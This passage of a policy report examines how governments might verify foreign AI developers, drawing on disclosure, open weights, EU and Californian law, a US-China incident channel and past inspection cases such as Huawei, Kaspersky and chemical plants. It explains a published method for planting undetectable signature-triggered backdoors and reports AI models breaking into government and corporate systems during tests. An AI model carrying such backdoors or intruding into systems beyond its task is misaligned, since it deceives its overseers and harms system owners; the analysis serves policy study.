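| Open weights | The developer, once | Most of what that model can do | The next model, and well-hidden behaviour |

### What developers and their staff choose to reveal

Model reports, such as the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, are easiest to check when the model is for sale, because outsiders can repeat some of the tests. Anthropic published 244 pages about Mythos Preview but withheld the model, so officials in Beijing could not try it themselves.

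A developer can also delay a report that the law does not require. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one and published a short model card the following month. An analyst can't tell from such a delay whether the company was in a hurry or disliked its results.

Incident disclosures are sometimes easier to check, because the victim has records too. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australian officials could compare this account with their own server logs, but the logs would not show whether anyone at OpenAI had intended the model to enter the service.

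Counting such admissions is a bad way to compare developers. Suppose one company has 10 accidents and admits to 8, while another has 40 and admits to 2. The first company would look four times as careless, even though it had a quarter as many accidents.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would rather not disclose. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at what he considered reckless safety risks. He gave up his job, so foreign analysts had reason to believe he was sincere. But a sincere employee can be wrong, and may know nothing about the company's work for its government. California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to American authorities, but someone who took documents about those dangers to Beijing could go to prison. A Chinese engineer who took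 DeepSeek's documents to Washington would risk at least as severe a punishment.

### Why careful disclosure can alarm a rival

A developer cannot easily show that it has dealt with a danger without revealing that the danger exists. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model might help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A careful company would do this, but foreign governments also learned from the announcement that an American company might have built something that could help make such a weapon. Mythos had a similar effect on a larger scale, since Chen Yixin's warning was about abilities that Anthropic itself had announced.

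Disclosure can change a foreign government's estimates of how likely a model is to be used against it and how much damage that would do. It is reassuring only if the expected damage, the product of the two, falls. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will use an American model against China, and that this would do 100 units of damage, so the expected damage is 30 units. A thorough safety report then convinces Beijing that the developer is careful, which lowers the chance to 20 per cent. But the report also shows that the model could do 200 units of damage, so the expected damage rises to 40. At a 20 per cent chance, the report in this example would reassure Beijing only if its damage estimate stayed below 150 units.

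An honest report would instead lower both estimates if Beijing had imagined a far more dangerous model than the one Anthropic built. Developers therefore gain most from openness when rivals overrate them, although a company looking for investors may not want to correct that impression.

Disclosure can also help an attacker. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to verify compliance, but what it sees may also show where those forces are, how well they are protected, and how to destroy them. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal, even if both would have kept it.

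One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors wanted access to sensitive sites to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, but some of those sites belonged to the security services that kept him in power. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, and American and British forces bombed some of their buildings in December 1998. Iraq, as it turned out, had no stockpiles left to hide, but it kept obstructing inspectors at least partly out of fear, which made it look guilty.

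The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier problem when they agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972. Satellites were already photographing the silos, so the agreement revealed little new information.

AI developers hold information of both kinds.

| What a developer could reveal | How it might reassure a rival | How the rival might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The location and power supply of every data centre | The rival could estimate total compute | It could choose what to sabotage |
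| How the developer guards its model weights | Theft by a third party would look less likely | It could plan its own theft |
| How the safeguards work | The rival could judge whether they are serious | It could look for ways around them |
| Training methods | The rival could see what the model was trained to do | It could copy them |
| Full results of hacking tests | The rival would know the model's limits | It could learn which attacks work |

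Site details are especially risky to disclose because serious people support the idea that rival states should deter each other by threatening sabotage. A developer that listed its data centres to prove it had no secret ones would be giving potential saboteurs a list of targets. Model reports are safer because a company can publish a score without publishing the attack that produced it. But a score alone proves less, because the reader has to trust the company's account of the test.

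A company can give Britain's AI Security Institute details that it would never give China, because it doesn't expect Britain to use them for sabotage. A public summary of the institute's findings would be more independent than the developer's own report, but a Chinese analyst might discount it as one ally vouching for another.

### Open weights as an inspection

Publishing a model's weights lets any government inspect the model. American testers do not need permission from Zhipu or Moonshot to run a published model on their own computers, remove its refusals, train it further to see what else it can do, and examine the calculations inside it as it answers.

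They can also check whether an online service is running the model its owner says it is. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. It statistically compared each service's answers with those a copy running on the published weights gave to the same prompts. At 11 services, the answers did not match. Those services may just have been using compressed versions to save money. The test requires access to the weights, so outsiders could not have run it on a closed model.

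Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a developer can add a backdoor that testers have almost no chance of finding if they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The seller can add a rule that reverses the decision whenever the application contains a valid signature, which a fraudster could hide in tiny changes to the figures. Ordinary applications would almost never contain one, so the bank could test the model for years without finding a case. For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid the backdoor from someone who could read every parameter.

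The second result does not cover large language models, so American testers may be able to find such a backdoor in a Chinese model. But it would be unwise to treat a clean test as proof that the model has no backdoor.

The weights also contain no information about the next model, or about a stronger version that the developer has kept for itself or its government. Publishing them gives Washington a better estimate of the threat, but it also adds to the number of people who could carry it out. Unlike an inspector at a missile factory, who leaves without a missile, an American official who downloads GLM-5.3 has the whole model, and so does any criminal who downloads it.

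Chinese evaluators have no comparable way to examine closed American models. Some could reach the public versions through resellers, against the developers' terms, but those versions have safeguards on. Developers give the versions without safeguards to testers they choose, such as those at CAISI. Chinese evaluators also could not be sure the answers they received were genuine, since American agencies have advised companies to alter their replies to suspected copiers.

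Washington may lose this advantage, because Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. If it did, US intelligence agencies would lose some of their best evidence about Chinese developers and would again have to rely on estimates of how many chips those developers have.

### What a foreign government can demand by law

A government can also compel disclosure if the developer wants to sell in its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported when the powers took effect.

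The Commission's first major cases may be against American companies. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Other developers will have noticed that the Commission's questions followed the companies' own disclosures, and some may decide to disclose less.

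The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before it goes on the market, and the intrusions happened during tests. If the lawyers who make this argument are right, the Commission could examine a finished product but not the experiment in which an earlier version broke into somebody's network. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission might learn nothing about the version of Claude that the NSA uses, even if it learns a great deal about the one a German bank uses.

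Europeans have had less success getting information from a Chinese developer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply completely insufficient. It could not make the company answer, but it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

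China has little of this leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither sells its models there. Chinese officials also cannot count on learning what the European Commission finds, since it has to protect trade secrets. At most they would see a fine, a public decision or a change in the product.

California's law on frontier AI produces more public evidence. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Lying can cost a company up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but a court case that exposed its executives' emails could hurt it much more, so a compulsory report is somewhat more believable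 than a voluntary one. The law lets companies black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, which are often what a foreign analyst would most like to read.

Outsiders learn much less from China's pre-launch reviews. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of registered services but not the developers' safety assessments, so foreigners learn that DeepSeek has passed but not what the examiners found.

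A developer's disclosures to its own government can make a rival government more worried. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of Hand* that the ministry shares these reports with organisations including the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers could use a flaw before anyone fixes it. If Chinese AI starts finding flaws by the thousand, this rule could give Chinese intelligence early access to all of them.

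### Government evaluators inside American companies

Some members of Congress also want the US government to see more of what AI companies are doing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither was law on 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

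How much Chinese officials learned from the evaluators would depend on who could read the evaluators' reports. If the reports were secret, Chinese officials would know only that somebody outside the company was looking for dangerous faults, and that the American government had people inside the company who would learn early of any model that could break into foreign networks. If the reports were public, Chinese officials could read some of the findings, but American officials would first remove whatever they thought an adversary could use. Chinese officials would learn the most from a stolen copy of a full report, including which weaknesses the company had not yet repaired.

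Inside evaluators would therefore do more to reassure a Chinese official who feared an American accident than one who feared an American attack. Similarly, few people in Washington take comfort from Beijing's own reviews of Chinese AI.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

The two governments have also agreed to hold direct talks on AI. Trump and Xi Jinping made the agreement during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States.

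That setting differed from the two countries' AI talks under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side then. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the lead. Trade negotiators meet often and know each other well, but they do not usually investigate hacking or test models.

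A near miss may have made the matter more urgent. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, retells a CNN story from 18 September about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. American military analysts had used a chatbot to study the ship that spring, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped a planned boarding of the ship. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the talks that began two days after CNN's story.

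Both governments published the results of Xi's visit to Washington on 26 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in three sentences of its seventh point. The two sides would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

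The American version is nearly the same except for the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes a White House fact sheet that calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term. The White House said both sides had agreed to this term, but the Chinese text uses only "AI". The difference could be pure vanity, but it could also matter if an ordinary chatbot caused an incident and one government argued that the channel covered only more advanced systems.

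On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods reveals less than sharing results, so it may be about as much transparency as either side can tolerate at first. It also proves less, because a government could adopt an excellent test and not disclose that its own model had failed it. China's public summary listed no specific areas of work, EconoTimes reports.

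It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

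The largest gap is that the 2026 texts do not say which incidents would require a government to use the channel. In 1971, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. An American model breaking into a Chinese hospital would presumably be serious enough to report. The report about the cargo ship might not be, since no model had escaped and the software had misled only its own users, yet it could have led to an armed confrontation. Wang writes that the two sides had not settled who would decide what was serious enough to report, and that Beijing did not want Washington to decide alone.

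The texts also put no duty on companies. The Soviet and American governments owned the weapons covered by the 1971 agreement and could expect their own officers to report an accident. In AI, the first people to notice that a model has escaped will probably work for its developer. Under California's law, their report would go to a state office, which has no duty to pass it to Beijing. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to their authorities within hours, but those authorities don't have to tell other governments. In the week before the summit, ABC News reports, OpenAI called for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure, so at least one developer might be willing to use one.

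A channel for alerts also helps only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the AI channel or what either side should do after an alert.

Even a prompt alert might not convince a foreign government. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident even if it had ordered the attack. The timing of the alert would help Beijing judge whether to believe it. A warning that arrived before the company noticed the intrusion, with a list of the affected computers and instructions for locking the model out, would ruin a real attack, so an attacker would be unlikely to send it. An explanation that came only after Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion would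 be much less convincing. But to send the early warning, Washington would have to reveal how the model got in and which of its developer's safeguards had failed.

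## What happened when companies opened themselves to a foreign government

Companies in other industries have tried to reassure foreign governments by letting outsiders examine their products or premises. China's Huawei showed British reviewers its source code. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened review centres, and TikTok offered to run its American business under outside supervision. In 1994 the American drug company Pfizer received Russian visitors who were looking for signs of a hidden biological weapons programme. Chemical companies around the world have admitted international inspectors since the late 1990s, and only these inspections became a lasting source of reassurance.

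### Huawei's code in Banbury

Huawei opened its evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It owned the centre and employed the reviewers, but each reviewer had to pass the same vetting as British intelligence staff. In 2013 a parliamentary committee complained that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The following year the government set up an oversight board, chaired by a senior intelligence official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Outside auditors checked each year whether the company's headquarters was interfering with the centre.

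The reviewers read the code for equipment in British phone networks and reported any flaws to the phone companies and the government. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board agreed that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 it would give only "limited assurance". The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why.

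Part of the trouble was that the reviewers could not show they were reading the right code. Phone networks run a finished program that people can't read, so the reviewers had to build that program from the source code themselves and compare it with the one Huawei had supplied. They tried this with four products, but Huawei's build process was so untidy, with outdated tools and leftovers from earlier builds, that the comparison was impractical on any useful scale. After eight years, nobody could be confident that the source code reviewed in Banbury exactly matched the software running on British networks.

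The code they did read was poor. In 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, many of them basic mistakes that could cause serious harm. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state.

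Huawei (2019) overstated the board's findings when it announced that the board had confirmed there were no back doors in Huawei's equipment. The NCSC had assessed only the defects it knew about, and it expected to find more in products the centre had not yet examined. A spy might also disguise a back door as an ordinary programming mistake, and Huawei's code had many such mistakes to hide it among.

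The board said that finding so many faults was a sign that the arrangement was working. That is reasonable, since British phone companies learned about weaknesses that any country's hackers could have used. In January 2020 the government still thought it could manage the risk. It barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the new 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent.

In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered phone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The US government and a group of rebel Conservative MPs had also been pressing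 for a ban, so the chip restrictions may not have been the only reason. The reviewers had found nothing in those months that would explain the change. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reports that the board's next review found limited progress and still judged the known risks manageable.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and it regularly receives new instructions from its maker. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products because it feared that Russian intelligence could exploit that access. Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative the next month and opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018.

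Government officials and business customers could visit a Kaspersky centre to read the source code, the updates and the rules the software used to recognise viruses. They could also build the program from its code and compare it with the version on sale, which the reviewers of Huawei's code had struggled to do. Kaspersky also moved the processing of North American users' threat data to Switzerland. But visitors saw the product for a few days, while the Banbury staff worked on Huawei's code for years. No government is known to have published findings as detailed as Britain's.

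In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency warned customers to replace Kaspersky's software. It argued that Moscow might force the company to carry out an attack, or use the company's systems without its knowledge. Kaspersky's code had not changed, but the invasion had changed what Germans expected of the Russian state.

Two years later the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and cybersecurity software in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*, the department had never used this power before. In explaining the ban, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) notes that Kaspersky did not dispute that it was subject to Russian jurisdiction and had to comply with requests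 from the FSB, Russia's security service. The bureau added that the risk had nothing to do with how well the software caught viruses.

Some of the dangers on the bureau's list would not appear in any source code. Kaspersky could delay a protective update for selected customers while Russian hackers attacked them. It could also tell Russian intelligence which computers were running a program with a known weakness. An inspector who had read every line of code in Zurich would not have learned whether Kaspersky would later follow orders to do either.

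Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. The bureau replied that staff in Russia could still reach the systems, and that Kaspersky's leaders could change its internal data policies at will. It treated Russia's power to compel the company as decisive, so even a perfect inspection of the product might not have changed the decision. Outsiders cannot fully judge whether that was fair, because the bureau's detailed answer to Kaspersky's proposals is confidential. The public text mentions the transparency initiative only in a footnote about the Swiss servers.

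### TikTok's Project Texas

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a company based in Beijing. After President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's American business in 2020, TikTok tried to negotiate a way to avoid the sale. In August 2022 it sent its final proposal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. TikTok called the plan Project Texas, after the home state of its American partner, the software company Oracle.

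Under TikTok's plan, a new subsidiary would handle Americans' personal data, and the US government would approve its key managers. Oracle would store the data and inspect the source code, including the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. The government would be able to order TikTok to shut down in some circumstances. TikTok put part of the plan into effect without waiting for an agreement, and said it had spent more than $2 billion doing so.

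The $2 billion was weak evidence of TikTok's intentions, because a company that intended to obey Beijing would also have paid it to keep about 170 million American users. The money was a sunk cost, like the testing laboratory in the earlier example. The shutdown power was a more promising signal because it exposed TikTok to a penalty for misconduct. But it applied only if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on data, and officials doubted that they would notice either violation.

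They also objected, according to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), that some data would still reach China, ByteDance would still write the code, and its executives would still direct much of the business. The Justice Department put the code at about 2 billion lines and said Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. Officials thought that even if Oracle checked everything, China could influence what Americans saw through commercial features that a code review would not catch. TikTok's staff could already promote or suppress individual videos.

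The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. But it said that ByteDance had censored material outside China at Beijing's demand, and the court noted that TikTok never squarely denied this. ByteDance had also acknowledged in 2022 that employees had improperly obtained journalists' data while looking for the source of leaks. Officials predicted that the new subsidiary's staff "would not resist" pressure from ByteDance, even if they knew it came from Beijing. The D.C. Circuit deferred to that prediction, so no independent body ever decided whether Project Texas would have worked.

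Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell or leave, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 TikTok's American app passed to a joint venture in which Oracle and two investment firms hold 45 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's 20 per cent limit. The joint venture has different owners but keeps much of Project Texas. Under the terms that the House Republican Policy Committee describes, Oracle manages the cloud that stores Americans' data, and the software and data flows are closely monitored.

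Washington then became easier to satisfy than it had been in 2022, when it turned down two years of detailed offers because it did not trust ByteDance to keep its word. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concludes that officials may use the app because ByteDance no longer controls it. The Justice Department's lawyers relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for the facts about the venture's independence and its retraining of the algorithm. In August, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) told agencies that they could allow TikTok on government devices.

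Beijing has less power over a company with mostly American owners, even if the app looks the same. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) therefore goes too far when it infers that the original fears were nonsense because Americans never had to download a new app. But the change in ownership only helps if ByteDance has really given up control. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), Brendan Ballou, a lawyer for investors in TikTok's competitors, relays a former employee's claim that ByteDance and TikTok still work closely together. The investors would benefit if a court agreed, and the government said it would ask for a dismissal. An inspector with access to both companies could help settle whether the claim is true.

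### Chemical plants under a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons but has to let a huge industry keep making and using chemicals for legitimate purposes. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some ballpoint pen inks, but one reaction turns it into mustard gas. Companies that make or use such chemicals above set amounts report them to their own government. The government passes the reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which chooses plants to visit.

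The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gives two days' notice to a plant that handles thiodiglycol and five days' notice to most ordinary chemical works. The inspectors tour the site, compare its records with the government's declaration, and can take samples. They check whether the plant is making what the government said it was making and whether any banned chemicals are present, so they don't have to judge the company's character.

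*Managed access* protects the host's other secrets. A company can cover equipment, log off its computers and put away papers, as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' question some other way. The inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that identifies only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a sample doesn't reveal the recipe for a new pesticide. These rules ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

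From 2014 until the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year:

| Type of plant | Inspections planned each year |
|---|---|
| Making small permitted amounts of the most dangerous chemicals | 11 |
| Handling chemicals one or two steps from a weapon, such as thiodiglycol | 42 |
| Making chemicals with large commercial uses that can also serve in weapons | 19 |
| Other chemical works | 169 |

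Nearly 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years. Inspectors visited plants with the most worrying chemicals far more often.

The chemical industry helped design the treaty and its inspections. American manufacturers advised the negotiators, and companies in several countries hosted trial inspections before the treaty was finished. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, particularly after Iraq had used it in the 1980s with the help of Western supplies. They also risked losing exports if their countries stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members. When the US Senate was deciding whether to ratify in 1997, the manufacturers' association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. Companies also found inspections easier to accept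 because their foreign competitors would face them too.

Even so, American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

The inspectors have mostly found mistakes in paperwork, and no routine visit to a commercial plant is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. The inspections may deter cheating, or cheats may work somewhere else. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Six months later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013. Members can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site they suspect, at short notice, but none has ever done so. Routine visits therefore give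 fairly good evidence about commercial plants, but much weaker evidence about what a government is hiding elsewhere.

### Russian inspectors at Pfizer

In 1989 a Soviet laboratory director named Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a vast biological weapons programme that broke a treaty Moscow had signed in 1972. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug enterprise. Mikhail Gorbachev denied everything when George Bush and Margaret Thatcher asked him about it. In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, conceded that the country had not fully complied with the treaty.

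Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, and that President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass false reports to Moscow. Anyone at Biopreparat also knew from their work that a drug factory could hide a weapons plant.

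That belief affected how Soviet visitors interpreted what they saw. In December 1991 a team toured four American sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the American programme. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, describes the trip in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). The visitors insisted on looking inside a dome they found suspicious, and it held salt for icy roads. Alibek concluded that the Americans had no programme, but he writes that the official report in Moscow claimed they did. He told this story after emigrating to the United States, where it was welcome. Still, he had spent his career building Soviet weapons on the assumption that American ones existed, so he would have had good reason to want to find them.

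In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on the Trilateral Process. Each side could visit the other's non-military biological sites, take samples, interview staff and record what it saw, with some protection for commercial secrets. The access was generous, but it was based on a joint statement that did not create an independent body to choose the sites or judge the results. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either.

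American and British teams went first. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, they found a supposed vaccine plant with reinforced bunkers and far more capacity than they thought vaccine production needed. The Russians made their return visits in early 1994. Their American stops included Pfizer's plants at Groton, Connecticut, and near Terre Haute, Indiana. They had reason to choose the Indiana plant, because the US Army had built it during the Second World War to produce anthrax bombs. Pfizer later took it over to make antibiotics.

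A Russian who suspected a hidden programme would expect to find a former weapons factory with large fermentation tanks, and so would an American who knew the plant's history. Western accounts say the Russians were looking for proof that the United States had kept the site in reserve. The visits did not persuade Moscow to drop its accusations, and the Americans and British came back from Russia more worried about Pokrov than before.

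David Franz, an American army scientist, described to the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) a Moscow negotiation he took part in around October 1994. The two sides haggled over how many laboratories each could visit, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. Franz thought the Americans were mistaken to try to force a confession, and that sending more scientists to work on a shared problem would have been better for both countries.

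The process broke down because Russia would not open its defence ministry's biological laboratories on terms the others accepted, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. American drug companies remained wary of inspectors. Their trade association opposed routine visits when governments tried to add inspections to the 1972 treaty, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets.

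### Reciprocity, treaties and the question asked

Inspection may work better when both sides submit to it, a treaty supports it, and inspectors ask about a particular activity. The chemical inspections have all three features.

| Case | Did both sides submit? | Did a treaty provide for it? | What did the inspecting side want to know? | What settled the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | No | No | Is the code safe, and might Beijing exploit it? | American chip sanctions and politics |
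| Kaspersky | No | No | Could Moscow use the company? | Russian law, and Commerce's distrust |
| TikTok | No | No | Would staff resist Beijing? | A change of ownership |
| Chemical plants | Yes | Yes | Does the plant match its declaration? | Regular inspections, which continue |
| Trilateral Process | Yes | No | Is there a secret weapons programme? | Russia's refusal to open military sites |

Reciprocity was not enough by itself, since the Russians and Americans both opened sites and remained as suspicious of each other as before. It may even have given Moscow a reason to accuse Pfizer, because a counter-accusation made Russia's own record look less unusual. In the chemical industry, reciprocity mattered because no company had to fear that inspections would burden it and spare its foreign rivals.

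The chemical treaty probably did more to reassure governments. It let an organisation that neither Washington nor Moscow controlled choose which plants to inspect, set the rules before anyone was under suspicion, and made it expensive to stay outside. Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok each had to persuade a government that could change its requirements at any time. Yet Russia belonged to the treaty and apparently kept a nerve agent, so membership did not prove that a government was sincere.

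The Huawei case is the best evidence that how much a review can settle depends on the question, because the British were asking two. The first was whether Huawei's code was well made. Reviewers could test this, and their answer was so well supported that the board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, approved the 2019 report unanimously. The second was whether China might one day exploit Huawei's position. The same reviewers, with the same access, could not test this, and people went on disagreeing about it as they had before the centre opened.

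An AI developer that let foreign reviewers examine a model could expect similar results. The reviewers could tell whether a hospital was running the version they had tested, provided the developer kept better records than Huawei did. They might also find and publish embarrassing faults. But they could not tell what the company would do if its government gave it an order. Inspectors in a data centre could answer other narrow questions, such as how many chips it holds.

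Five cases are too few to separate these causes. The one success had every advantage, including some unrelated to inspection. Most governments had already decided that chemical weapons were not worth keeping. An army also needs tonnes of them, and making that much takes equipment that inspectors can see, whereas a stolen or hidden AI model fits on a few disks.

The famous cases may also be misleading because failures attract more attention. CFIUS, which rejected Project Texas, supervises more than 200 agreements, most of them secret, with other companies. Some of those companies may have satisfied the US government by offering much less than TikTok did. If so, inspection works more often than these five cases suggest, at least for less important companies.

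Three of the five also involve Western governments judging Chinese or Russian companies. There is less evidence of how China and Russia judge Western companies, but it looks similar. Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let the Chinese government examine the source code of Windows. In 2014, a year after the Snowden leaks, China barred Windows 8 from new government computers. Microsoft opened a transparency centre in Beijing in 2016.

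## Verifying what an AI developer is doing

Verification means checking, by agreed methods, that a party is doing what it says, without relying on its word. It can check conduct but not intentions, so governments must first turn their worry about a frontier developer into a rule whose violations someone could detect.

If Chinese officials fear that an American developer will surprise them with a much more powerful model, they might ask for a ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder rule, under which American and Chinese developers could still train such models but would have to declare them in advance and let the other side monitor the work. Each country would then get some warning. Daley admits that the rule would not appeal to a government that expected a short lead to bring it a lasting monopoly.

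A developer could also obey the rule and still build something dangerous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set that problem aside and ask how a government could check compliance with whatever rule it had agreed to. They break the task into four checks:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. That work obeyed the rule.
3. The declared data centres did no other large job.
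4. There are no hidden data centres.

A government that wanted to break the rule would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the government would build a hidden data centre, and the system would be only about 30 per cent effective.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. The layers cover computing jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so inspectors could ignore anyone with only a few chips.

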